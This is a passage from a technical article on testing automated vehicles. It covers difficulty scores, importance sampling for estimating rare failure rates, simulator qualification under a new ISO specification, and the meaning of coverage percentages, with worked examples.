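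The comparison is rough because people answered a larger set of candidate questions than the models did. The researchers also kept a question only if at least one model had failed it in trials, so the exam shows that such failures exist and where they cluster, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

The gap between people and models varies widely across other visual tests. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting connected shapes, while the best of six models scored 10.6%. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra beat people by 7 points on questions such as which object is closer, and by 14 points on harder questions about which objects count as near.

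#### Predicting difficulty from the task description

A score can come from sources other than human effort. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) tried to predict difficulty from task descriptions, using 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks and the results of 497 agents. Their inputs included how uncertain language models were about each word when reading another model's reasoning about the task. They compared the predictions with difficulties estimated by item response theory.

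The rank correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.225 on a benchmark that was new to the predictor. Description length alone gave a correlation of about 0.1. These correlations are a weak basis for a safety claim, but the predictor could help someone choose which of 1,000 new tasks to try first. The researchers estimate that the method uses about one twenty-fifth of the text processing that ten runs per task would need.

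Krsteski and Meyer also found that *AUC*, a popular measure, can make a useless difficulty score look good. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. They gave every task the same difficulty and still got 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often whatever the task. Difficulties fitted to the actual results reached 0.937. A developer therefore has to check the ranking of the tasks separately from the ranking of the agents.

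Large prediction errors are useful too. A task that is much harder than predicted may be impossible or have a faulty grader, and one that is much easier may have appeared in the agents' training data.

### What driving studies have found

Driving has similar mismatches, such as robotaxis' trouble with stopped school buses. But few published studies check a criticality or complexity score against an automated driver's own collisions. Westhofen and colleagues point out that researchers designed traditional measures, such as time to collision, mainly to analyse human behaviour.

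One direct check is in *Identification of Challenging Highway-Scenarios for the Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, which introduced the complexity score with 13 attributes. The researchers, at the Technical University of Munich, simulated a simple automated car in recorded motorway scenarios. They chose the 650 with the lowest scores, the 650 nearest the average and the 650 with the highest, then removed accidents that were not the car's fault:

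| Complexity | Scenarios left | Accidents caused by the car | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 645 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Average | 595 | 13 | 2.2% |
| Highest | 416 | 22 | 5.3% |

The accident rate rises about 17-fold, which supports the score, but the researchers had to discard 234 of the 650 most complex scenarios. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths and couldn't react, so they sometimes ran into the back of the simulated car. The simulated car also drove poorly, while the people in the original recordings had no accidents.

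Even here, most of the accidents would probably lie outside the top group. The full collection has 67,455 scenarios, so each group of 650 is about 1% of it. If the middle 98% had the same accident rate as the average group, they would produce about 1,450 accidents, compared with about 34 in the top 1%, so a developer who tested only the most complex 1% would find about 2% of the accidents.

In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (2022), Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo tested whether a difficulty score carries over to a new driving system. They trained a model on simulations of several planners, the software that decides how a car moves, including 5,600 runs in which a planner caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it didn't. The model learned to score ten-second recordings of traffic by how likely a planner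 was to cause a collision or near miss. The researchers then scored 20,000 randomly chosen recordings from a later period and ran a substantially different planner on them. This planner collided more often in recordings with higher scores.

This is good evidence that some difficulty is common to different planners, though all of them came from one company. The scores are deliberately uncalibrated. Collisions are so rare that the researchers discarded most of the safe runs before training, which inflates the scores. The highest-scoring tenth of the recordings had an average score of 0.56. The new planner collided in about 1.5% of all recordings, so even if every collision fell in that tenth, the rate there would be only about 15%. Part of the gap arises because the score also covers near misses.

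A car that passes a hard scenario may still fail an easier one, so a developer needs to test both. Li and colleagues call a car "rational" if passing one test means it will also pass any less critical test. They define one test as more critical than another if it leaves the car fewer safe courses of action, all of which would also be safe in the other test. Most of the eight openly available autopilots they tested were not rational. For example, a car might brake correctly when a van cuts in 20 metres ahead, but when the van cuts in 30 metres ahead, try to overtake it and hit a vehicle in the next lane.

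### Scores learned from the system's own failures

A developer can also train a score on the failures of the system under test. The method in *Continual Driving Policy Optimization with Closed-Loop Individualized Curricula* (2023) runs the current car on a random sample of scenarios, trains a predictor on the collisions, and uses the predictions to choose scenarios for training the car further. It then repeats the cycle with the improved car.

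If a developer checks a trained difficulty score on the same runs that trained it, a high correlation shows little more than that the predictor memorised the results. Checking it on new scenarios solves that problem, but only for the version of the car that produced the failures. Suppose version 1 often misses pedestrians at night, so the trained score is high for dark streets. An update fixes this but makes the car brake late in low sun. Testers who still use the old score will concentrate on dark streets and report that the car passes nearly all the tests it rates hardest, even though low sun is now a greater problem.

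Tuning or training a planner on difficult scenarios can make it worse at easier ones. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021), tuning a planner on a mix of ordinary and challenging scenarios greatly reduced its collisions in the challenging ones but made its regular driving worse. Bronstein and colleagues found that planners trained only on the highest-scoring tenth of recordings did no better than the standard version on the easiest recordings, and sometimes did worse.

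Even a change of settings can reverse which kinds of question are harder for a model. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with little reasoning, it passed their strict test on 55% of mathematical and algorithmic families and 67% of visual ones. With more reasoning, the same model passed on 98% and 70%, respectively.

After each update, the developer therefore needs new results from a random sample of scenarios across all scores, including the lowest. Old failures are still worth keeping as a separate set of tests. *Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) generates variations on a past failure, such as different weather, while preserving its cause. If the new version passes the original but fails the variations, the engineers have probably fixed only that example and not the underlying fault.

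### One score for everyone or one for each system

The Munich researchers argue for a score that doesn't depend on the system, partly because independent inspectors could use it for spot checks when certifying vehicles. Engineers can also analyse a database once and reuse the results for many similar systems, as Vater and colleagues propose. A common score is also fairer, because if each company defined "hard" by its own car's failures, two companies could both report passing 90% of hard tests without sharing a single test. A company also can't make a fixed set of tests look easier under a common score by changing its car.

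A system-specific score is useful because the same scenario can be much harder for one system than for another. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) ran two planners on the same 64 cases of a vehicle braking ahead. Changing one constant in the scenario generator raised the first planner's failure rate from 13% to 42% but the second's only from 8% to 11%, so no single number could describe how much harder the new scenarios were for both.

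*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar result for training. Training on hard scenes not tailored to a particular planner reduced one planner's collisions but didn't help another. Scenes built around each planner's weaknesses worked best for both.

The disagreement depends on how much different systems' failures overlap. The Waymo results and the shared errors in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest a fair amount of overlap, so a score trained on several systems may be a reasonable compromise. It would still miss a fault that only one system has. Regulators need a common score to compare companies, but a claim that a particular car is safe has to rest on that car's measured failure rate in each band of the score, including the easy one.

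## Testing mostly hard scenarios and correcting the failure rate for it

Testers need to observe failures to measure a failure rate, and a good car produces very few in ordinary driving. They therefore favour hard scenarios, where each run is more likely to reveal a fault. But the share of hard tests that a car fails doesn't show how often it fails on the road. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) gives an example. The simulated car crashed in about one test in 310 when other vehicles deliberately challenged it, and in about one in 6.3 million when they drove normally.

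The car was the same in both cases, but its crash rate was 20,000 times higher in the first because of how the researchers chose the tests. Milder or harsher tests would have given a different figure. A company's 99% pass rate on hard tests therefore doesn't measure how often its car would fail in ordinary driving, however well the company designed the tests.

### Weighting each result

*Importance sampling* corrects for the choice of tests. Let p(x) be the probability of scenario x in real operation, and let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is then

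P(failure) = Σ I(x) p(x)

over all scenarios. Suppose the testers draw scenarios from a different distribution, q(x), that favours hard ones. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P(failure) = Σ I(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

This is the average result of scenarios drawn from q, with each failure counted at a weight of p/q. The testers can therefore run n scenarios from q and calculate

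estimate = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

If q draws close cut-ins 100 times as often as they occur in traffic, a failure in one of them counts as a hundredth of a failure. Since p comes from estimates of exposure, any error in those estimates also affects the corrected failure rate.

Testing mostly hard scenarios can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a failure rate. With ordinary sampling, estimating a failure rate r from n runs gives a relative standard error of √((1 − r)/(nr)). For a failure with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per encounter, reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 million runs.

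Now suppose that q makes 10% of runs fail, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵. The average is 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶, as it should be. The variance of a single result is

0.1 × (10⁻⁵)² − (10⁻⁶)² = 9 × 10⁻¹²

or nine times the square of the failure rate. The relative error after n runs is therefore √(9/n), which reaches 10% at 900 runs.

| | Ordinary sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that fail | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 |
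| Weight of each failure | 1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| Runs needed for a 10% error | 100 million | 900 |
| Failures expected in those runs | 100 | 90 |

Both methods need roughly the same number of failures, but importance sampling produces them much faster. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) describes a perfect sampling distribution q that would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they really occur. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one run would be enough to measure it. Nobody can build this distribution without already knowing the failure rate, but testers can try to approximate it.

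### A fault that the tests never draw

Suppose the car has two faults, each of which causes a failure once per million encounters. It brakes too late for close cut-ins, and it doesn't recognise pale trailers. The true failure rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶. The testers know only about the cut-ins and choose a q that never draws a trailer. Their 900 runs give an estimate of 10⁻⁶, half the true rate, with a 10% error bar. The error bar doesn't reflect the missed failures, because the testers calculate it from the spread of their results, and none of those results involve a trailer. With 90,000 runs, the error bar would shrink to 1%, but the estimate would still be about half the true rate.

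Strictly speaking, the method doesn't allow this choice of q. Zhao et al. and Feng et al. both state that q must give some probability to every scenario in which a failure could really occur. But testers don't know where all the failures are.

DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains a common safeguard, the *defensive mixture*. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, draws part of the test budget from the targeted distribution and the rest from normal operation. If 10% of the tests come from normal operation, they include every scenario at least a tenth as often as it really occurs, so no weight can exceed 10. Measuring the cut-in fault to within 10% then takes about 1,010 runs, only slightly more than the 900 needed without the mixture.

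The mixture meets the mathematical condition, but testing with it probably won't reveal the trailer fault. Trailer failures now occur in one run in 10 million, so only about one test campaign in 10,000 would include one. In the other campaigns, the estimate would still be half the true rate. In the campaign that included a trailer failure, that single failure would have a weight of 10 and push the estimate to about 1%, or 5,000 times the true rate. Statisticians call the method *unbiased* because the average estimate over all possible campaigns is correct, but a developer runs only one campaign.

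An upper bound on the failure rate is more cautious than an estimate. The research behind DNV's article derives an upper bound that holds at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. But if testers assume nothing about where failures occur, their only evidence about untargeted faults is the 100 or so runs from normal operation. With no failures in those runs, they can rule out only failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence, or above about 7% at 99.9%. To get a much tighter bound, they need many more runs or an assumption about where failures occur.

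### From lane changes to whole trips

Zhao and colleagues were among the first to use importance sampling to test automated cars. They took 403,581 lane changes from recordings of traffic in Ann Arbor and kept the 173,692 in which the car behind was closing in. They used these to model the speed of the vehicle changing lanes, the gap between the vehicles and the time to collision. The car under test was a computer model with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake based on a 2011 Volvo V60.

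Zhao and colleagues chose q with the *cross-entropy method*. They simulated a batch of lane changes, shifted the distribution towards those that ended in failure, and repeated. They then estimated the crash rate to within 20%, at 80% confidence, with about 4,000 simulated miles, compared with 47 million for ordinary driving. Across conflicts, crashes and injuries, the method was roughly 2,000 to 20,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

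Much of that gain came from skipping the miles between lane changes. For conflicts, in which the car enters a danger zone around the other vehicle, importance sampling reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The total speed-up was a factor of about 2,770, so skipping the miles between lane changes contributed a factor of about 170.

#### The curse of rarity

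A lane change with three variables is a small problem compared with a trip through a city, where dozens of road users are constantly making decisions. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that such trips combine two difficulties. The first is the "curse of dimensionality", which means that the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables. The second, which they call the *curse of rarity*, is that dangerous events are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them, and rarer events require more data.

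Rare events and large numbers of variables are hard to handle together. Deep learning can handle many variables, but it learns poorly when only one example in a million is useful. Importance sampling can handle rare events, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

The variance grows because each run's weight is a product of ratios, one for every decision whose probability the testers changed. Suppose they change 1,000 decisions, and each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. A few runs with huge weights then mostly determine the estimate.

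#### Changing only a few decisions

Feng and colleagues dealt with this by changing as few decisions as possible. At critical moments, the most dangerous nearby vehicle may make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The other vehicles behave as they would in normal traffic, so their ratios are 1. A neural network learns how likely the hostile manoeuvre should be in each situation.

Training the network was hard because the data contained almost no dangerous events. In a simpler task, where a network only had to cause crashes, ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The researchers then removed the uneventful time steps, which were 99.3% of the total, and the network learned. They call this method *dense* reinforcement learning.

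They tested the method in simulation and on two tracks in Michigan. The track car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car and the road were real, but the surrounding traffic existed only in a simulator linked to the car. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Normal traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
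|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the two-lane simulation, the weighted crash rates also matched those in normal traffic for each type of crash, within the precision of the tests. But Feng and colleagues found that when the policy controlling the hostile traffic was trained on data it had collected itself, it caused more crashes as training went on, yet its weighted estimate fell below the true rate. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging policy. They could detect the error because they had also run about 234 million simulated tests in normal traffic. That comparison would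 take far more tests for a much safer car.

#### Current versions

Several of the same researchers published a successor in October 2026. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests that outside assessors can run without access to a car's software. The first resembles a driving-licence test and gives a pass or fail on each skill in a list. The second uses importance sampling to estimate the crash rate over whole trips. *Part II* (2026) applies both tests to a newer version of Autoware in a simulated urban test track. Autoware passed on 6 of 14 skills and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the rate of human drivers.

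In the skills test, the researchers deliberately sampled high-risk cases more densely and left out trivial ones, so the collision rates don't measure how often such crashes would happen on the road. Autoware collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 2.6% of the left turns across traffic. The researchers also included low-risk cases, and they cite a study that found that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

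The confidence level attached to a pass assumes that a car that passes one case is also likely to pass similar ones, within a range that narrows as the cases get harder. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested could fail an easier case after passing a harder one, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A crash rate of one per 330 miles is high enough to measure without importance sampling, since about 33,000 miles in normal simulated traffic would produce 100 crashes. A car as safe as human drivers would need about 33 million miles to produce the same number, so importance sampling becomes more valuable as cars get safer.

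The two current approaches differ in how they decide what to test more often. Liu and colleagues multiply the probability of each manoeuvre by the chance that it leads to a crash, which they estimate with a model of a human driver. If a human would have no trouble, the surrounding traffic behaves normally, so faults that only the automated car has, such as failing to detect a pale trailer, appear no more often than in ordinary simulation. The test did reveal one such fault in Autoware, which stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts. Its developers have since fixed the fault.

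DNV fits a statistical model to the tested system's own results. The model estimates where the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions lies and suggests new tests near it. In trials on an adaptive cruise control and a four-rotor drone, this method gave tighter bounds on the failure probability than ordinary sampling. The drone was harder because it has more variables, which increased the risk of relying too heavily on an imperfect model.

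### Searching for failures without measuring their rate

Many methods for generating hard tests search for the most dangerous scenarios they can find and don't try to estimate a failure rate. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, by Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), describes one of the newest, an evolutionary algorithm that repeatedly alters and combines the most dangerous scenarios found so far. It scores each scenario based on how close the two vehicles come or, if they collide, on their relative speed.

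A simple search of this kind may return 50 versions of the same crash. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore divide the scenarios into "species" and keep the best of each. They compare scenarios by the angles between the vehicles at the most critical moment, because scenarios with different starting positions can end in nearly the same crash.

Engineers who want to fix faults may need only a search that finds crashes, since one reproducible crash is enough to start work. But if the search produces 50 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 5% rate mostly reflects how good the search is. A better algorithm would find more crashes with the same car. Zhao and colleagues similarly object that worst-case testing ignores how likely the worst cases are, so it may not compare two designs fairly.

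Weighting the results afterwards usually isn't possible either. The weights require q, the probability with which the testers drew each scenario, and an evolutionary search has no fixed q because each scenario depends on those before it. In practice, the developer can instead use the failures from the search to design a q, then run a fresh batch of tests drawn from it.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) combines searching for failures with measuring how often they happen. It treats the environment, such as the surrounding traffic, as an opponent that learns to cause failures and records the probability of every choice it makes, so the weights can be calculated during the search. In a small grid world where about 4 in 1,000 episodes ended in failure, the method needed around 550 episodes on average, compared with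 19,300 for ordinary sampling.

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous, deliberately ignoring how likely each scenario is. A scenario might count as dangerous if, for example, the time to collision falls below one second. An advantage of this measure is that developers don't need large amounts of traffic data to calculate it. The paper also shows that weighting each scenario by its probability turns this measure into the crash rate.

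Without those weights, the result depends on how the developer describes a scenario. Suppose cut-in gaps range from 5 to 60 metres, and the car crashes whenever the gap is below 10. Crashes then fill 9% of the range. If the developer uses one divided by the gap instead, as Zhao and colleagues did in their model, the same crashes fill 55% of the range. A crash rate would be the same under both descriptions.

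### When simulation results count

Most of these methods need thousands of runs, so developers use them mainly in simulation. The estimate is then the failure rate of a simulated car in simulated traffic. To use it as evidence about the real car, developers have to show that the simulated car and traffic are both realistic enough.

Small errors in the simulated car can change the result of a hard test. In the earlier example, a car driving at 30 m/s has a stationary object 75 metres ahead, and after a one-second delay it has 45 metres left. If the simulator lets it brake at 10.5 m/s², it stops with 2 metres to spare. If the real tyres manage only 9.5 m/s², it hits the object at 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h. Importance sampling makes such errors matter more because it draws many scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing. Running more simulations reduces the random error but doesn't correct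 the error in the tyre model.

Simulated drivers must also make mistakes at a realistic rate. In the October 2026 study, they sometimes fail to notice one of the six vehicles nearest to them. The researchers adjust how often each kind of mistake happens until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics. With human drivers only, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records.

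This is a close match, but the researchers had tuned the simulation to crash statistics. Predicting the crash rate of a city whose records were not used in the tuning would be a stronger test. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no real data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times at lights.

#### The ISO standard

On 7 October, ISO (2026) published the first internationally agreed way to judge whether a simulator is good enough, a publicly available specification (PAS) called *ISO/PAS 34506:2026*. It sets out criteria and procedures for qualifying *virtual test environments*, both open-loop and closed-loop. In an open-loop test, the system receives a fixed series of inputs and its responses don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, they do, so a car that brakes late gets closer to the vehicle ahead.

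Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, from November 2026, lists three levels of qualification:

- the performance of the simulation environment
- the process by which it was developed
- how it is used

According to ISO's summary of the draft, the scheme covers tests run entirely in software and may extend to tests that include real hardware or a whole vehicle. The track tests with a real Lincoln and virtual traffic would be whole-vehicle tests.

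The specification doesn't cover the validation of individual models, such as those for sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the performance of the driving system itself. A developer would still need separate evidence that the simulated camera misses the same objects as the real one, and that the simulated tyres grip like real ones. Wayve, which develops automated driving software and contributed to the specification, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

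The specification supports two sets of United Nations rules, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Highways News reports that these rules require manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and to show that their test environments are credible. Qualification under the ISO scheme can support an application for approval under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes an appendix on assessing the credibility of simulation tools.

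### Whether the generated scenarios are realistic

A common objection to generated tests is that they include things no real driver or vehicle would do. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) divides the problem into behavioural bias, such as a simulated driver swerving into the car being tested for no reason; kinematic bias, such as a van moving sideways faster than its tyres allow; and distributional bias, such as a test set containing far too many head-on crashes.

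Impossible movements are the easiest to prevent. Javanmardi and colleagues restrict their search to paths that obey the laws of motion and the limits of the vehicles. Liu and colleagues exclude cut-ins that would require harder braking than any human driver in their recordings managed. This braking limit removes unavoidable crashes, but it may also remove some that an automated car could have prevented by reacting faster.

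Importance sampling partly protects the estimate from implausible behaviour. If a manoeuvre almost never happens in real traffic, p is tiny and a crash that follows from it adds almost nothing to the estimate. A search for failures has no such correction, so an absurd crash counts as much as a likely one. The protection depends on the accuracy of the traffic model, though, and models have the least data on extreme manoeuvres. If a model makes a hostile cut-in ten times too likely, every crash that follows from the cut-in gets ten times too much weight.

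Another reply is to start from real crashes. The human-behaviour paper introduces CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that fit the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated road users. This should make the behaviour and the mix of crashes more realistic. But crash records come mostly from collisions between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car. For example, a robotaxi that often brakes for shadows may be hit from behind in ways that are rare in those records.

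## Working out what a coverage percentage covers

Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have touched. A figure such as "98% coverage" means little until we know what the set contains, how much each item counts, and whether the system passed. The same test suite can have 100% coverage or almost none, depending on these three things.

Suppose a car is tested in all 1,000 conditions on a list and fails in 50. One company might report 100% coverage because it ran every test, while another might report 95% because it counts only passes. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, object that most definitions of coverage in automated driving are simple pass/fail ratios with no clear link to the operational design domain.

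### Two demands on a coverage measure

In *Situation coverage*, Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) require that testers can calculate a coverage measure as a percentage and can reach 100% in practice. Testers can't calculate the share of a system's faults that their tests have triggered, because nobody knows how many faults there are. They can calculate the share of all possible road maps they have tested if map size is limited, but there are far too many maps to reach 100%.

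Their example is a simulated car on roads that run only north, south, east or west. A junction has a road in at least one of these four directions, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes. The car also meets four types of road user: cars, bicycles, lorries and pedestrians. If each shape and each type has to appear once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If each type has to appear at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. Fifteen runs, each with one road user at a different junction shape, can cover all 19 cases but only 15 of the 60 combinations.

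A suite that ticks all 60 boxes can still miss a fault. A turning lorry takes longer than a car to clear a junction, and its rear may swing out. A car that doesn't allow for this might start its own turn too early, but only if the two vehicles arrive from certain directions at certain times, and the boxes don't specify direction or timing.

Putting all these encounters in one box assumes that the car either handles all of them or fails in all of them. Alexander and colleagues call this the *uniformity hypothesis* and argue that a coverage measure has little value without a reason to believe the hypothesis. Every measure in this section depends on some version of it.

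### Condition tags

The simplest kind of set is a list of tags, such as rain, night, roundabout or cyclist. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) ask whether a scenario database covers the relevant aspects of a domain. According to the SUNRISE project's review, *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, they count the scenarios with each tag and calculate what share of the recorded driving time, and of the relevant road users, belongs to at least one scenario. These are separate checks because a database could contain every tag and still leave out half of what the test cars recorded.

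Tagging scenes by hand is slow. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), a project of Stanford University and the self-driving company Nuro, automates it for 95 types of traffic conflict from a study of human drivers. People label a small set of scenes, and a model that takes images and text as input learns from them and labels many more. A smaller model then learns to predict those labels from data the car's perception software has already processed.

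The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on the quality of the labels. Errors matter most for rare tags. Suppose a conflict occurs in 10 of 100,000 scenes, and the software wrongly adds its tag to 1% of the others. About 1,000 scenes then have the tag by mistake, so the conflict would probably count as covered even without the 10 real examples.

### Ranges and combinations

For a numerical parameter, testers can divide the range into bands and count the bands that contain a test. The cut-in gap of 5 to 60 metres, for example, makes five bands of 11 metres. The difficulty starts when a scenario has several parameters. Suppose it has ten, each with five values, and the developer runs five tests. The first test sets every parameter to its first value, the second sets every parameter to its second value, and so on:

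| Items to cover | Number of items | Share covered by the five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 10 × 5 = 50 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 45 × 25 = 1,125 | 20% |
| Triples of values | 120 × 125 = 15,000 | 4% |
| Full combinations | 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 | 0.00005% |

There are 45 ways to choose two parameters out of ten, and each choice has 25 pairs of values. The developer could truthfully report 100% coverage of parameter values after testing one full combination in every two million.

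*Combinatorial testing* aims for a level in between. Software picks tests so that every pair of values, or every triple, appears in at least one of them. Because one test contains 45 pairs, a few dozen tests can cover all 1,125. Wotawa (2022), at Graz University of Technology, describes finding critical driving scenarios by using the method with ontologies, which are structured descriptions of what a traffic scene can contain.

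The evidence for testing only small combinations comes from conventional software. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed failures in products such as medical devices, a web browser and a web server. In each product, one or two factors were enough to trigger about 70% or more of the failures, and no failure needed more than six. If driving software behaved the same way, testing every combination of six values would find nearly every failure that all 9.8 million tests would find. Covering those combinations would still take at least 15,625 tests (5⁶).

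This probably doesn't carry over to a system that learned from data. A programmer writes rules with a few conditions each, such as "if it is raining and the speed is above 80". A neural network can calculate its output from all its inputs together, so nothing in its design limits a failure to two or three factors. The failure with the pale trailer in the first section needs three: pale paint, a bright sky and a position across the road. A suite of 40 tests can cover every pair of values, but it can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of those three parameters. Even testing every combination of the listed parameters won't help if paint colour isn't one of them.

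Some failures of learned systems may still involve only a few conditions. A car trained on too few snowy nights might fail whenever it snows at night, and a test of all pairs of conditions would include that case. The 2004 data can't show how common such failures are, because none of it came from neural networks.

Testers can also measure coverage inside a neural network. The SUNRISE review describes *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test has activated. This measure has the same weakness as covering the 50 single values, because tests can activate every neuron at least once while producing very few of the possible combinations of active neurons.

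#### Gaps that a checklist misses

According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026), most coverage arguments consider factors one at a time or in combinations of two or three. The paper instead describes a traffic scene as a network of road users, linked by relations such as following, driving alongside or approaching from the opposite direction. It then searches for 18 common patterns in 17,000 recorded scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator.

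One pattern, a cut-out at an intersection, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane, appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes but only 0.3% of the simulated ones. Scenes that combined following with overtaking made up 15.2% of the real data and 1.8% of the simulated data. A checklist would probably not reveal either gap, because 0.3% of the 2,050 simulated scenes is about six, and one scene is enough to tick off a pattern. The 18 patterns also accounted for only 62% of the road users in the two collections.

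### Building up coverage of a whole domain

Weissensteiner and Stettinger, who work at the chipmaker Infineon, calculate coverage of the operational design domain from the bottom up. They start with the probability curve of a parameter, such as the gap in a cut-in, and divide it into sections with one test value each. The test's contribution is the area under the curve between the ends *a* and *b* of its section:

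contribution = ∫ₐᵇ f(x) dx

Each test represents a share of real cut-ins. These shares combine to give the coverage of each concrete scenario, then of the logical scenario, and finally of the domain.

They suggest 99.73% as a possible threshold, which is the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of its mean. At the cut-in rate from the second section, the remaining 0.27% amounts to one cut-in every 79 hours.

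The SUNRISE review notes that a measure built this way treats each parameter separately and assumes that the list of logical scenarios covers the whole domain. If a scenario has ten independent parameters and the tests cover 99.73% of each, about 2.7% of real events have at least one value outside the covered ranges (1 − 0.9973¹⁰). In the other 97.3%, every value is within the covered ranges, but the tests may have included hardly any of the combinations of values that occur.

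A developer could also reach 100% with a single test by letting one gap represent all the others. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore add a limit on the variance within each section. If gaps are spread evenly from 5 to 60 metres, five equal sections are 11 metres wide, and the gaps in each have a standard deviation of 3.2 metres. With 50 sections, the standard deviation is 0.32 metres. If one company used five sections and another used 50, both could claim full coverage, although the second tested ten times as finely.

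*K-means clustering*, the method used to choose the test values, keeps them close to the cases they represent and gives common cases more weight, so it needs fewer tests than an even grid. But the sections of the curve that these values represent are widest in the tails, and the closest cut-ins are in one of those tails.

### Equal weights, exposure and risk

Using the area under the curve means weighting by exposure. Testers can also count every item equally, or weight it by its share of the risk. Suppose that a robotaxi's left turns across traffic fall into four classes and that every failure does the same harm:

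| Conditions | Share of turns | Failures per million turns in the class | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 70% | 1 | 11% |
| Dry, night | 20% | 1 | 3% |
| Rain | 9.9% | 2 | 3% |
| Light fog | 0.1% | 5,000 | 82% |

A suite that tests everything except fog covers 75% of the classes, 99.9% of the turns and 18% of the risk, while one that tests only rain and fog covers 50%, 10% and 85%. Measured by exposure, the first suite looks nearly perfect, but it misses most of the failures, as would a suite without the rare class in the first section's example.

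Equal weights are useful for finding untested classes because a rare class counts as much as a common one. But the percentage depends on how finely someone divides the list. If the developer splits dry days into seven classes by time of day and tests each, the first suite's coverage rises from 75% to 90%, even though it still doesn't test fog.

Exposure weights don't have this problem, since splitting a class also splits its weight. Developers can also calculate them without knowing anything about the car, so they are suitable for comparing companies.

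Risk weights are closest to what a safety claim needs, but they require a failure rate for every class, including those that nobody has tested. A developer who guesses that the car fails in fog as rarely as in rain would calculate that the first suite covers 99.8% of the risk. The weights also change with the software. If an update reduces failures in fog to 50 per million turns, the first suite's coverage rises from 18% to 96% without any new tests.

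#### A published score with equal weights

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published an "ODD Coverage Score" for tools that generate driving scenarios. It rates six dimensions from 0.1 to 1 and averages them, so each counts for 16.7%:

- road types
- presence of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users
- complexity of the road layout
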